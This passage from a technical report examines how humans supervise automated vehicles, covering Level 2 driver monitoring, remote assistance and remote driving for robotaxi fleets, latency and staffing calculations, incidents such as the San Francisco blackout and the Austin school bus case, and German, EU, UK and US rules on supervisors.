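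The second crash involved a hands-free Level 2 system with a driver-monitoring camera. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at night on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing its driver. NHTSA opened a defect investigation and reported in January 2025 that the cruise control did not respond to stationary objects when the Ford was travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or faster. Ford had designed it that way to avoid braking for false detections.

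At that speed, the driver alone was responsible for noticing the stopped car and braking, and needed to know this. At 113 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 108 metres to stop. Dipped headlights often do not show an unlit car that far away. Koopman argues that a feature that works most of the time can be more dangerous than one that never works, because drivers cannot learn where its limits are. An example is a cruise control that brakes for a stopped car at 90 km/h but not at 110 km/h.

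A driver can look ahead continuously and still expect the car to brake, so a rule about gaze would not have exposed this weakness. It would have shown up in a test where drivers approach a stationary car at night, at more than 100 km/h, after a long drive without errors, and testers measure the share who avoid it. If fewer than 90% succeed, the manufacturer has to change the car or disable the feature at night on roads with these speeds.

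### Whether people can supervise good automation

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that the new Level 2 rules give drivers an unreasonable task. Drivers keep full legal responsibility, have to watch for long periods and must then act in a split second. ETSC also criticises the reliance on drivers being "visually engaged" as the main safeguard. Eleven invited experts at a workshop described in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) similarly agreed that drivers' control at Levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful.

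The workshop produced opinions, not measurements, and its paper assumes that even a Level 3 driver must stay vigilant at all times. But a Level 3 driver is allowed to read, so much of the evidence on vigilance has little relevance to a properly designed Level 3 car. It applies directly to Level 2, where the driver must keep watching.

Those who think supervision can work rely on system design. Koopman expects drivers to become complacent but believes a Level 2 system can be safe if it actively manages the driver's attention, switches itself off outside its operational design domain and never does anything wrong too quickly for an ordinary person to correct. Hua and colleagues recommend messages that combine sight, sound and touch, and a continuous display of the system's status. Mercedes-Benz and BMW already use turquoise light on the steering wheel to show that their Level 3 systems are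 active. These measures plausibly address distraction, sleep and mode confusion, but they do much less to help a driver who is watching and expects the car to brake.

Regulators have little recent evidence to settle the matter. In January 2026, China's representative on the UN working party for automated vehicles asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions of Regulation No. 171 were safe enough, and Norway's representative raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the head of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses rather than correcting safety deficiencies. The working party's chair invited all delegations to send safety data. Norway welcomed the stronger driver monitoring in the 02 series but warned that, by allowing more hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres, the series might bring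 assistance too close to automation.

The sceptics have the stronger case on severe, sudden failures at Level 2. Monitoring can get more drivers to look at the road, but in the track test more than a quarter of the drivers who were looking still failed to act. An analyst rating such a failure C2 should have results from drivers who have grown used to the system, because drivers are still suspicious of it on their first day. The design argument is much stronger for slow failures, because even a complacent driver may have time to correct the car if it drifts gently, gives a clear signal and needs only light steering.

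## Specifying the remote operator's task, connection and workload

A Level 4 vehicle has to reach a safe stop by itself, but it may then need a person to help it past a closed road or a crash scene. A remote operator has not seen the last few minutes of the journey, as a driver in the car usually has. The operator also sees the scene only through cameras and may have other vehicles waiting.

### From the call to the hand-back

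In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. Markey's office published his letter together with replies from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The companies describe roughly the same sequence:

1. The vehicle detects that it cannot continue, or is not certain enough to continue alone.
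2. It stops, slows down or carries on cautiously, depending on the problem.
3. It sends a request, which waits in a queue until an operator with the right training is free.
4. The operator's workstation connects and shows camera pictures, often with the vehicle's own proposed plan.
5. The operator works out what is happening.
6. The operator answers a question, approves or suggests a path or, at Tesla, drives the car as a last resort.
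7. The vehicle checks any advice against its own sensors, acts on it and drives on, and the operator takes the next request.

In one of Motional's examples, a robotaxi encounters unusual traffic controls near a pick-up point. It stops and sends its plan to an agent, who can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. If an object then appears in the path, the car stays stopped, whatever the agent has advised.

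Waymo's cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed alone, and Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A specification should separate these requests from those that require the car to wait for an answer, because only then does a late answer leave the car standing in the road.

The hand-back is simple after remote assistance because the automation kept driving throughout. After remote driving, the operator has to return control to the automation. The automation has to confirm that it is ready, and the operator has to know exactly when the automation takes over, or nobody may be steering for a few seconds.

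### Giving advice and taking the wheel

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović et al., 2022) sorts the possible teleoperation designs into six types, three forms of remote driving and three forms of remote assistance.

| Design | What the operator provides | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steering, acceleration and braking | Carries out the commands |
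| Shared control | The same | Corrects commands that would cause a collision |
| Trajectory guidance | A path and a speed | Follows both |
| Waypoint guidance | Points to pass through | Chooses its own speed and movements between them |
| Interactive path planning | A choice between paths that the vehicle proposes | Drives the chosen path |
| Perception modification | A correction, such as that an object is only an empty bag | Plans and drives by itself |

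A remote driver using direct control must make continuous corrections, so delayed video soon leads to bad steering. A delay of a fraction of a second makes little difference to a remote assistant who corrects the vehicle's perception, because the assistant sends only a single message.

Brecht and colleagues (2024) held an expert workshop to compare such designs across situations that automation cannot handle, and identified several suitable designs rather than a single best one. Their ranking rests on expert judgement, so it can help a company decide which designs to test, but it does not measure how well operators perform. Tener and Lanir argue in *Driving from a Distance* (2022) for command-based interfaces because remote driving demands so much of the operator's attention. With these interfaces, the operator gives a high-level instruction and the vehicle determines how to carry it out.

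Tesla's letter to Markey describes both kinds of help. Tesla's operators can change a car's path or nudge it a short distance. Once they have exhausted the other options, they can take direct control, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h).

Waymo says it does not use remote drivers, but it has a tool for moving a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. The agent decides when and in which direction the car moves, so the requirements for that agent should resemble those for a remote driver.

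A low speed limit makes a crash less severe but does not prevent operator mistakes. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek (2026). In January 2026 another operator drove a Tesla into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both crashes happened in Austin with no passengers on board, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

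Electrek also reported a third crash, in Houston, for which Tesla told the US government that the driver was remote. Tesla has not published how often its remote operators drive, so a crash rate can't be calculated. But both Austin crashes happened within the speed limit that Tesla describes as a safeguard, so a requirement for this role needs a test of low-speed manoeuvring near kerbs and barriers as well as a speed limit.

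### What an operator misses at a distance

Camera pictures leave out much of what a driver uses. The operator cannot lean forward to see round a parked lorry, and can check the vehicle's blind spots only if a camera covers them. A flat picture gives weaker clues to depth, and a wide-angle lens makes nearby objects look further away. The operator also cannot feel the vehicle brake or a wheel touch the kerb, so has to judge speed and contact from the picture alone.

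Sound can matter as much, because a driver often hears a siren before the ambulance comes into view. Zoox says its operators can tell what sounds the vehicle picks up. Motional's agents have the exterior cameras and sensors but no cabin sound. A specification should list the sounds the operator needs for each task, such as a police officer's whistle at a junction.

The operator also missed everything that happened before the call. A driver who has just seen a fire engine turn into the next street knows why the traffic has stopped. Replaying the last ten seconds of video could supply some of this context, but it would lengthen the wait by up to ten seconds.

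In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter measured how long people need to understand a traffic scene on a screen. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long, and asked them to place the surrounding cars on a view from above. Participants placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

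The results are only a rough guide, because the participants were not remote operators and had to reproduce the whole scene. Still, an operator who connects to a moving vehicle faces a similar problem. An operator who only has to decide whether a gate is open may need much less time.

Waymo says the average time between a request and the advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's own work. That is plausible for a simple question but would be short for judging a path through moving traffic. A specification should therefore state, for each type of request, what the operator must check before answering. Before approving a path round a stopped lorry, for instance, the operator should check for oncoming traffic and for people who might step out from behind the lorry.

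### Delay and lost connections

The distance a vehicle travels during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay:

| Speed | 150 milliseconds | 300 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h | 0.7 metres | 1.3 metres | 2.2 metres |
| 50 km/h | 2.1 metres | 4.2 metres | 6.9 metres |
| 120 km/h | 5.0 metres | 10.0 metres | 16.7 metres |

Remote driving adds the video delay and the command delay to the driver's reaction time. At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres before it begins to brake if a driver inside takes one second to react. If the two delays total 300 milliseconds, a remote driver who reacts equally fast begins braking after 18.1 metres.

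Neumeier and colleagues tested 28 people in a driving simulator in 2019 and found that even a delay of about 300 milliseconds made their driving worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites this result as a warning about remote driving but acknowledges that no research has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Markey's office considers the difference a serious risk. The extra 100 milliseconds would matter a great deal for remote driving, but it is small compared with the time a remote assistant takes to answer. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second moves 1.25 metres in 250 milliseconds, and 25 metres in the five seconds an assistant might take to answer. The vehicle therefore has to check its path again as it sets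 off, wherever the assistant works.

An average can also hide long delays. May Mobility reported a usual delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds, but a worst case of 500. Remote driving needs a limit on the worst delay, and the vehicle needs to end remote control as soon as the connection exceeds it.

If the connection drops, the vehicle must detect the loss and make itself safe without help. Interiano says a lorry that gets no answer would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can drive on until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Motional says its cars come to a controlled stop. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without guidance. The objection is reasonable, since a car that has called for help because it cannot interpret some roadworks may also be unable to find a safe place to stop among them. The manufacturer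 needs evidence that its vehicles can stop safely without guidance in the situations in which they call for help.

During remote driving, the vehicle must react within a fraction of a second when valid commands stop arriving. If it brakes at 4 m/s² after half a second without a valid command (both figures are invented), it travels about 4.7 metres from the last command to a stop at an initial speed of 16 km/h, and about 31 metres at 50 km/h. This is one good reason to keep remote driving slow.

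A frozen picture can be more dangerous than a blank screen, because the operator may mistake an old picture of an empty road for a live one. The workstation should display the age of the picture, and the vehicle should discard commands that arrive too late. May Mobility says its system already blocks expired commands.

### What the companies disclosed and what they withheld

The figures below come from the companies' letters and their later answers to Markey's office.

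| Company | Where the operators work | One-way delay | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst | 7¾-hour shifts, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | About 7½ hours of active work |
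| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | Typically 9-hour shifts |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | Regular breaks; no hours given |

As of 17 February, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for about 43 vehicles. About half the assistants work in the Philippines, but only staff in the United States handle complex tasks, such as dealing with a collision. The fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by the end of November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

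Waymo's assistants respond to requests and do not continuously watch the vehicles, which protects them from the loss of vigilance that affects Level 2 drivers. A long run of similar questions is more likely to be a problem for them. Waymo measures both their correctness and their handling time, and a company that uses both measures should make sure that pressure to answer quickly does not encourage careless answers.

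All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. Waymo also withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios, its system boundaries and its answer to a question about crashes in which remote assistance played a part, calling the information commercially confidential. Motional answered that question, saying it had had no such crashes or near-misses.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) argues in a press release that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and says Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate. Koopman expects people to keep a role in the vehicles' behaviour, "and therefore a role to play in safety", for the foreseeable future (quoted in The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*).

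Waymo replies that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' performance, because the cars resolve most of them alone. That objection is fair for the total but not for the number of requests on which a car had to wait, which a company could publish instead, along with the waiting times. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can judge whether it has enough people to answer requests.

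Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Tesla told California's regulator its US-based operators know local road rules better and have better connections than Waymo's team in the Philippines. Tesla has not published delay figures or intervention rates to support this claim.

### How many people a fleet needs

The number of people a fleet keeps busy is, on average:

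people busy = vehicles × calls per vehicle-hour × seconds per call / 3,600

Because the companies keep their call rates secret, the inputs below are assumptions, applied to a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

| Calls per vehicle-hour | Seconds per call | People busy on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 25 |
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 1.4 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 120 | 200 |
| 4 | 120 | 400 |

For a fleet of this size, 70 people on duty could handle at most 1.4 one-minute calls per vehicle-hour, or 0.7 two-minute calls. On a difficult day, calls can become more frequent and take longer to resolve at the same time. The last row has eight times as many calls as the first, each twice as long, so it requires sixteen times as many people.

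A company also needs more people than the average number busy, because calls arrive irregularly. Telephone engineers estimate the wait with Agner Erlang's formula, which assumes that callers act independently and that call lengths vary randomly around the average. In the first row, 26 people would be enough on average, but 78% of vehicles would wait and the mean wait over all calls would be 47 seconds. With 30 people, 25% would wait and the mean would fall to 3 seconds. With 35, 4% would wait.

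Once calls exceed capacity, waits become much longer. Suppose 70 operators serve 3,000 vehicles and each call takes one minute, so they can handle 4,200 calls an hour. Each moving vehicle calls twice an hour and stands still until it gets an answer. The queue grows until only 2,100 vehicles are still moving, because that many generate exactly 4,200 calls an hour. The other 900 are standing still, and a new caller waits about 12 minutes. If each moving vehicle made four two-minute calls an hour instead, only 525 would still be moving, and the wait would be well over an hour.

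These examples exaggerate the problem for a fleet whose vehicles resolve most requests without an operator's help. They also assume that any operator can take any call, so the result is too favourable for a company such as Waymo, which certifies agents for particular types of request.

Zoox monitors its operators' workload and can bring in more operators, move calls to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet is the most dependable measure in a sudden surge, since trained staff may be hard to find at short notice. A requirement should set the waiting time at which the company must start withdrawing vehicles.

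### The San Francisco blackout

Erlang's formula assumes that vehicles call for unrelated reasons. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars reached dark traffic lights at the same time. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they request confirmation from an assistant that they may cross. Waymo had introduced this check during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

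According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The cars coped for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose far above the usual number and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area during those eleven hours. After more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo attributes some of the stops to ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March 2026 city hearing describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and the 829 cars averaged nearly two each.

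The Authority counted at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The surge therefore overwhelmed both the assistants who could move the cars and the hotline that emergency crews used to report them.

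Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' problems during the blackout appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The evidence largely supports him. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the technology could usually handle them, but there were too few people to give confirmations. However, the rule that made the cars wait for confirmation was part of their design, and nobody had matched it to the size of the fleet.

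Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This is more practical than keeping hundreds of extra assistants on duty for a rare event. But it removes a human check from many crossings, so Waymo needs evidence that its cars seldom misjudge a dark junction when nobody confirms the decision.

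Roy (2025) reports in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that Koopman and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings want additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. Koopman warned that an earthquake would have been worse than the outage. This is likely, because an earthquake could damage the mobile network and block roads while requests to remote operators were rising. A staffing requirement should therefore include at least one test in which most of the vehicles in a city call within a few minutes while part of the network is down.

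### A wrong answer in Austin

A remote assistant who answers promptly can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to wait. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

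No crash occurred. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the events, and investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

The car had already correctly stopped, and it faced no danger that required a quick answer. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an outdated picture. A delay of 150 milliseconds seems an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The NTSB's account does not cover what the assistant saw on the screen, so a poor camera angle, a misread question and haste all remain possible.

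The companies assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, and his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is more convincing for advice such as a suggested path, which the car can check for obstacles with its own sensors. When the car is unsure whether a bus has active signals and asks an assistant, it has no equally good way to check the answer.

A wrong "no" could send a car past children crossing the road, whereas a wrong "yes" would only make it wait briefly. A specification could therefore require a second assistant to confirm any answer that allows the car to pass. If each assistant wrongly answered "no" once in 200 cases (an invented figure) and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 40,000 cases. The actual reduction in errors would be smaller, because a bad picture could mislead both assistants.

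The assistant's answer explains only part of the school bus problem. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether that update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed it. The inquiry covers nearly 2,900 vehicles, a figure also given in International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

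### Harm that is only seconds away

Even a perfect assistant would be too slow to prevent most collisions. Suppose an operator is free immediately, the workstation connects in two seconds, and the operator needs seven seconds to understand the scene and one second to decide. With 0.3 seconds for transmission in both directions, the advice arrives after 10.3 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h has covered 143 metres by then. In the motorway example, the car reached the edge of its lane after 1.7 seconds. Better networks and more staff could not solve this, because the operator spends most of the time understanding the scene.

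As a design rule, remote help can resolve a stopped vehicle's situation but cannot be the safeguard against harm that is seconds away. The companies' designs mostly follow this rule. Waymo says its requests for remote help are not meant for avoiding collisions, and Tesla's operators can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how the work is divided between the car and the remote assistant. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked by itself but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb only after the collision. At that speed the car would have travelled about 38 metres in five seconds, so an assistant could not realistically have prevented the impact.

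A remote driver who is already steering can react to a hazard if the speed is low enough to allow for the delay. The requirements for this driver should be close to those for a driver in the car, and should include a maximum speed, a maximum delay and a test of braking for obstacles.

A stopped vehicle can still be dangerous, as the delayed ambulance in San Francisco shows. The specification must therefore limit how long a vehicle may block a lane before the company sends someone to move it, and set a shorter limit for vehicles blocking an emergency crew. A regulator would need to know how long vehicles had obstructed traffic to check these limits, but Waymo declined to disclose this for its disabled cars at the city hearing.

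## Establishing what the law demands of drivers and remote operators

A company can set its own staffing levels and waiting times, but the law also places duties on drivers, remote operators and their employers. Lawmakers write these duties for courts and licensing offices, so engineers must reword most of them before anyone can test whether a supervisor meets them.

### From a legal clause to a testable duty

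Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Gesetze im Internet, 1909), is a useful example because it covers both a driver who may look away and a supervisor outside the vehicle. The current text includes amendments of 12 May 2026. Under section 1a, anyone who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the car is the driver, even when not steering. Section 1b lets this driver turn away from the traffic and the controls, as long as they stay alert enough to resume driving without delay.

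An engineer can split section 1b into its elements and see which ones still need a figure or a definition:

| Element | What section 1b provides | What the engineer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The driver | Which drivers the tests must include |
| State beforehand | May turn away, but must stay alert enough to take over | Permitted activities, such as reading but not sleeping |
| Trigger | A takeover request, or obvious signs that the conditions for using the function no longer hold | A list of signals and of obvious signs |
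| Action | Resume driving | What counts as resuming, such as holding the lane steadily |
| Time | Without delay | A limit in seconds |
| Success rate | Nothing | The share of drivers who must succeed |

The trigger includes events without a takeover request. A driver who should have noticed that the function was no longer usable has broken the rule even if the car gave no signal. The engineer therefore has to decide which signs a person absorbed in a book would notice, and the car has to warn the driver of the rest.

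German civil law defines "without delay" as "without culpable delay". Whether a driver who takes six seconds to respond has complied may therefore depend on whether they needed that time to put down a laptop or spent it finishing an email. In either case, the car travels 200 metres at 120 km/h. A driver can obey the law and still take over too late to prevent a crash, so the engineer can't derive the time limit from the driver's legal duty.

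The Act also requires the car to signal the need to take over with "sufficient" time in reserve, but does not specify how many seconds that is. For a lane keeping system, the manufacturer can at least refer to the ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157.

### Germany's technical supervisor

A driverless vehicle in Germany needs a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres. The vehicle may drive only in an operating area that the authorities have approved, and it must be able to drive there without anyone watching it continuously.

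Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line. Section 1e requires the vehicle to stop by itself in a minimal risk condition, because it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. It must then propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge the manoeuvre. Section 1f requires the supervisor to assess the proposal and approve it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre is safe.

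The supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it, and must refuse and stop safely if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone. A tester can check this directly by sending a dangerous instruction on a closed track. The rule would protect less against an error like the one in Austin, where the car had no good way to check the assistant's answer about the school bus.

The supervisor has three other duties:

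- to deactivate the automated driving immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary
- to assess the vehicle's status signals and take any steps needed for road safety
- to contact the passengers immediately when the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition

The vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition by itself if it reaches a system limit, develops a fault that impairs its driving or loses the radio link. Under these rules, the supervisor has little to do in the first seconds of an emergency, consistent with the principle that remote help cannot be the safeguard against immediate harm.

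The law specifies a supervisor's qualifications much more precisely than response times. The implementing ordinance, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Gesetze im Internet, 2022), requires a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. The supervisor must also complete the manufacturer's training, hold a driving licence for the vehicle's class and pass a check of criminal and driving records, which excludes anyone with more than three penalty points.

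Supervisors may use helpers with three years' experience in road traffic or the motor trade. Helpers who approve manoeuvres need a driving licence for the vehicle's class. The manufacturer must train all helpers at least once a year and end the training with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. The ordinance sets no pass mark. It also does not expressly require the same annual test for supervisors, so a supervisor could qualify with an old degree and a single course. A company should test both supervisors and helpers, because a degree in mechanical engineering is weak evidence that someone can judge a gap in traffic from a camera image.

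Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, objected in its *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022) to a draft that would have required formal technical qualifications for helpers too. It argued that this would make recruitment harder and probably not improve safety. Bitkom had an interest in cheaper staff, but its objection was sound, and the final ordinance requires helpers to have experience instead.

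The ordinance also requires the supervisor to investigate why a stopped vehicle entered a minimal risk condition, and whether it needed to, before allowing it to leave that condition. If the investigation adds a minute to one-minute calls, the company needs twice as many people to handle them.

After a defect, the vehicle must be driven manually until it is repaired. Someone outside the vehicle may drive it only at walking pace and from at most 6 metres away, and driving faster requires a driver's seat. A German company therefore can't manually steer a broken vehicle to the roadside from a control room, and needs staff who can reach it. If the vehicle is endangering traffic, the company must remove it immediately and investigate afterwards.

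The ordinance relates directly to controllability classes. The manufacturer's hazard analysis must show how the vehicle reacts to faults and how this affects its safety and controllability. An analysis under Part 3 of ISO 26262:2018 satisfies the requirement for a state-of-the-art method. The ordinance also accepts the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448, so a manufacturer who uses the 2022 edition should explain in the application how the two relate.

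The Act obliges the vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, to store data that will provide some evidence of how supervisors perform. Section 1g lists the times at which someone approved a manoeuvre, the delay and bandwidth of the connection, and commands sent to the vehicle. It does not list the time of the vehicle's request. A company should store this too, because it needs both the request and approval times to calculate how long the vehicle waited.

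### A remote driver with limits in numbers

Germany regulates remote driving separately, under the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), which has applied since 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. A remote driver is legally the driver while they control the vehicle or are required to. They must be at least 21, have held the relevant licence for three years without a break, work for the vehicle's keeper and drive from within Germany. They may drive only one vehicle at a time.

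The ordinance contains the limits on equipment that most other rules lack. The video delay and the command delay may together reach 0.2 seconds before extra measures apply. That is below the roughly 300 milliseconds that made driving worse in the simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues. Above the limit, the workstation must warn the driver and calculate a lower speed:

adapted speed = current speed × 0.2 / measured delay in seconds

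At 80 km/h, a vehicle travels 4.4 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 64 km/h to keep the distance travelled during the delay at 4.4 metres. This is tolerable if the delay is brief, but if it stays above the limit, the ordinance requires a new calculation from the lower speed. A steady delay of 0.25 seconds therefore reduces the permitted speed from 64 to 51 km/h, then to 41 and 33, and eventually almost to zero.

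The vehicle may never exceed 80 km/h. For cars and vans, the forward view must cover at least 210 degrees horizontally and 40 degrees vertically, and the driver must hear the vehicle's surroundings and be unable to switch the sound off. The driver takes a breath alcohol test before work, and the workstation checks throughout that they are present and attentive. If the driver leaves the seat, ignores an attention warning or loses the connection, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

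Nearly all the ordinance's performance figures apply to equipment. The workstation must display a stopping distance that includes an estimate of how far the vehicle travels while the driver reacts, but the company chooses the reaction time. At 80 km/h, the vehicle covers 22 metres during a one-second reaction time, five times the distance allowed for the connection delay, yet the law sets no limit on this much larger part of the total delay.

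The company must also check regularly that drivers can do the job reliably, by accompanying them, reviewing recordings or using a simulator. The ordinance requires training on delay, workload, motion sickness and the transfer of control, but sets no minimum score. Each keeper must commission independent research on safety, the effects on the remote driver and whether the rules are suitable. The final report is due 36 months after registration, so the first reports under this ordinance may not appear before the end of 2028.

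A person's liability depends on whether the law treats them as a driver. According to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, the company operating the remote driving system counts as the keeper and is liable for accidents even without fault. The remote driver, like a driver in the car, is liable unless they prove that they were not at fault. The technical supervisor is not a driver and is therefore liable only under general negligence law, while the keeper of the driverless vehicle remains liable even without fault.

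### How the other regimes compare

The table compares the German rules with the main framework laws elsewhere. Secondary rules change more quickly than framework laws. For example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles began revising its rules in 2025, and the UK government plans to fully implement its 2024 Act in the second half of 2027. Applicants need to check those details on the day they apply.

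| Regime | Supervisor | Qualification | What the person must do | What the vehicle must do alone | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, automated car | Driver | Driving licence | Stay alert enough to take over; resume without delay | Drive lawfully and signal in time | Keeper without fault; driver unless they disprove fault |
| Germany, driverless | Technical supervisor | Engineering degree or technician's certificate, training, licence | Assess and approve manoeuvres; deactivate; contact passengers | Drive in its area, refuse dangerous instructions, stop safely | Keeper without fault; supervisor for negligence |
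| Germany, remote driving | Remote driver | Age 21, licence for three years, training | Drive one vehicle, attentively | Stop safely if the link or the driver fails | Keeper without fault; remote driver as a driver |
| France, rules of 2021 | Driver, or an authorised person who intervenes remotely | Licence for the driver; training and authorisation for the remote person | Answer takeover requests; or instruct and approve manoeuvres | Drive, request a takeover where there is a driver, reach minimal risk | Driver or keeper for damage, through the insurer; manufacturer for some offences during automated driving |
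| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Remote intervention operator, if the safety concept includes one | Mostly a matter for national law | Support the vehicle without driving it | Continue to perform the whole driving task | National law |
| UK, person on board | User-in-charge | Licence and fitness to drive | Take over after a transition demand | Drive safely and lawfully; cope if nobody takes over | Insurer first; authorised company for how the car drives |
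| UK, nobody in charge | Licensed operator, a company | Operator licence | Oversee the journey | Drive without a user-in-charge | Insurer first; the companies for breaches of their duties |
| California, driverless testing | Remote operator | Licence for the vehicle's class, company training | Monitor the vehicle and communicate with passengers | Reach minimal risk without a driver | General negligence and product liability law |
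| Texas | No required human supervisor | None for remote staff | No separate duty | Obey traffic law and reach minimal risk | Owner of the system counts as operator under traffic law |

The rules on remote driving affect a design particularly strongly. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets a remote operator support the vehicle but leaves all the driving to the automation. A company whose operators sometimes steer cannot call this remote intervention under the regulation. It must replace steering with approved paths or obtain separate permission for remote driving where national law offers it. The EU's Joint Research Centre publishes guidance on interpreting the regulation, but this guidance is not legally binding, so engineers should label requirements taken from it separately.

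In France and the United Kingdom, the end of the transition period can change who bears criminal responsibility. Under the French rules, the driver becomes responsible again when they take over, or when the transition period ends without a takeover. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the user-in-charge immunity for the way the car drives, but this immunity normally ends with the transition period. A driver who did not hear the signal to take over could therefore become responsible for a moving car without knowing it.

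The designer should make the signal noticeable to every permitted user, including someone who cannot hear it, and record when it began and when the period ended. The car must still be able to protect people if the driver does nothing, because the legal transfer of responsibility doesn't make the driver any more able to steer.

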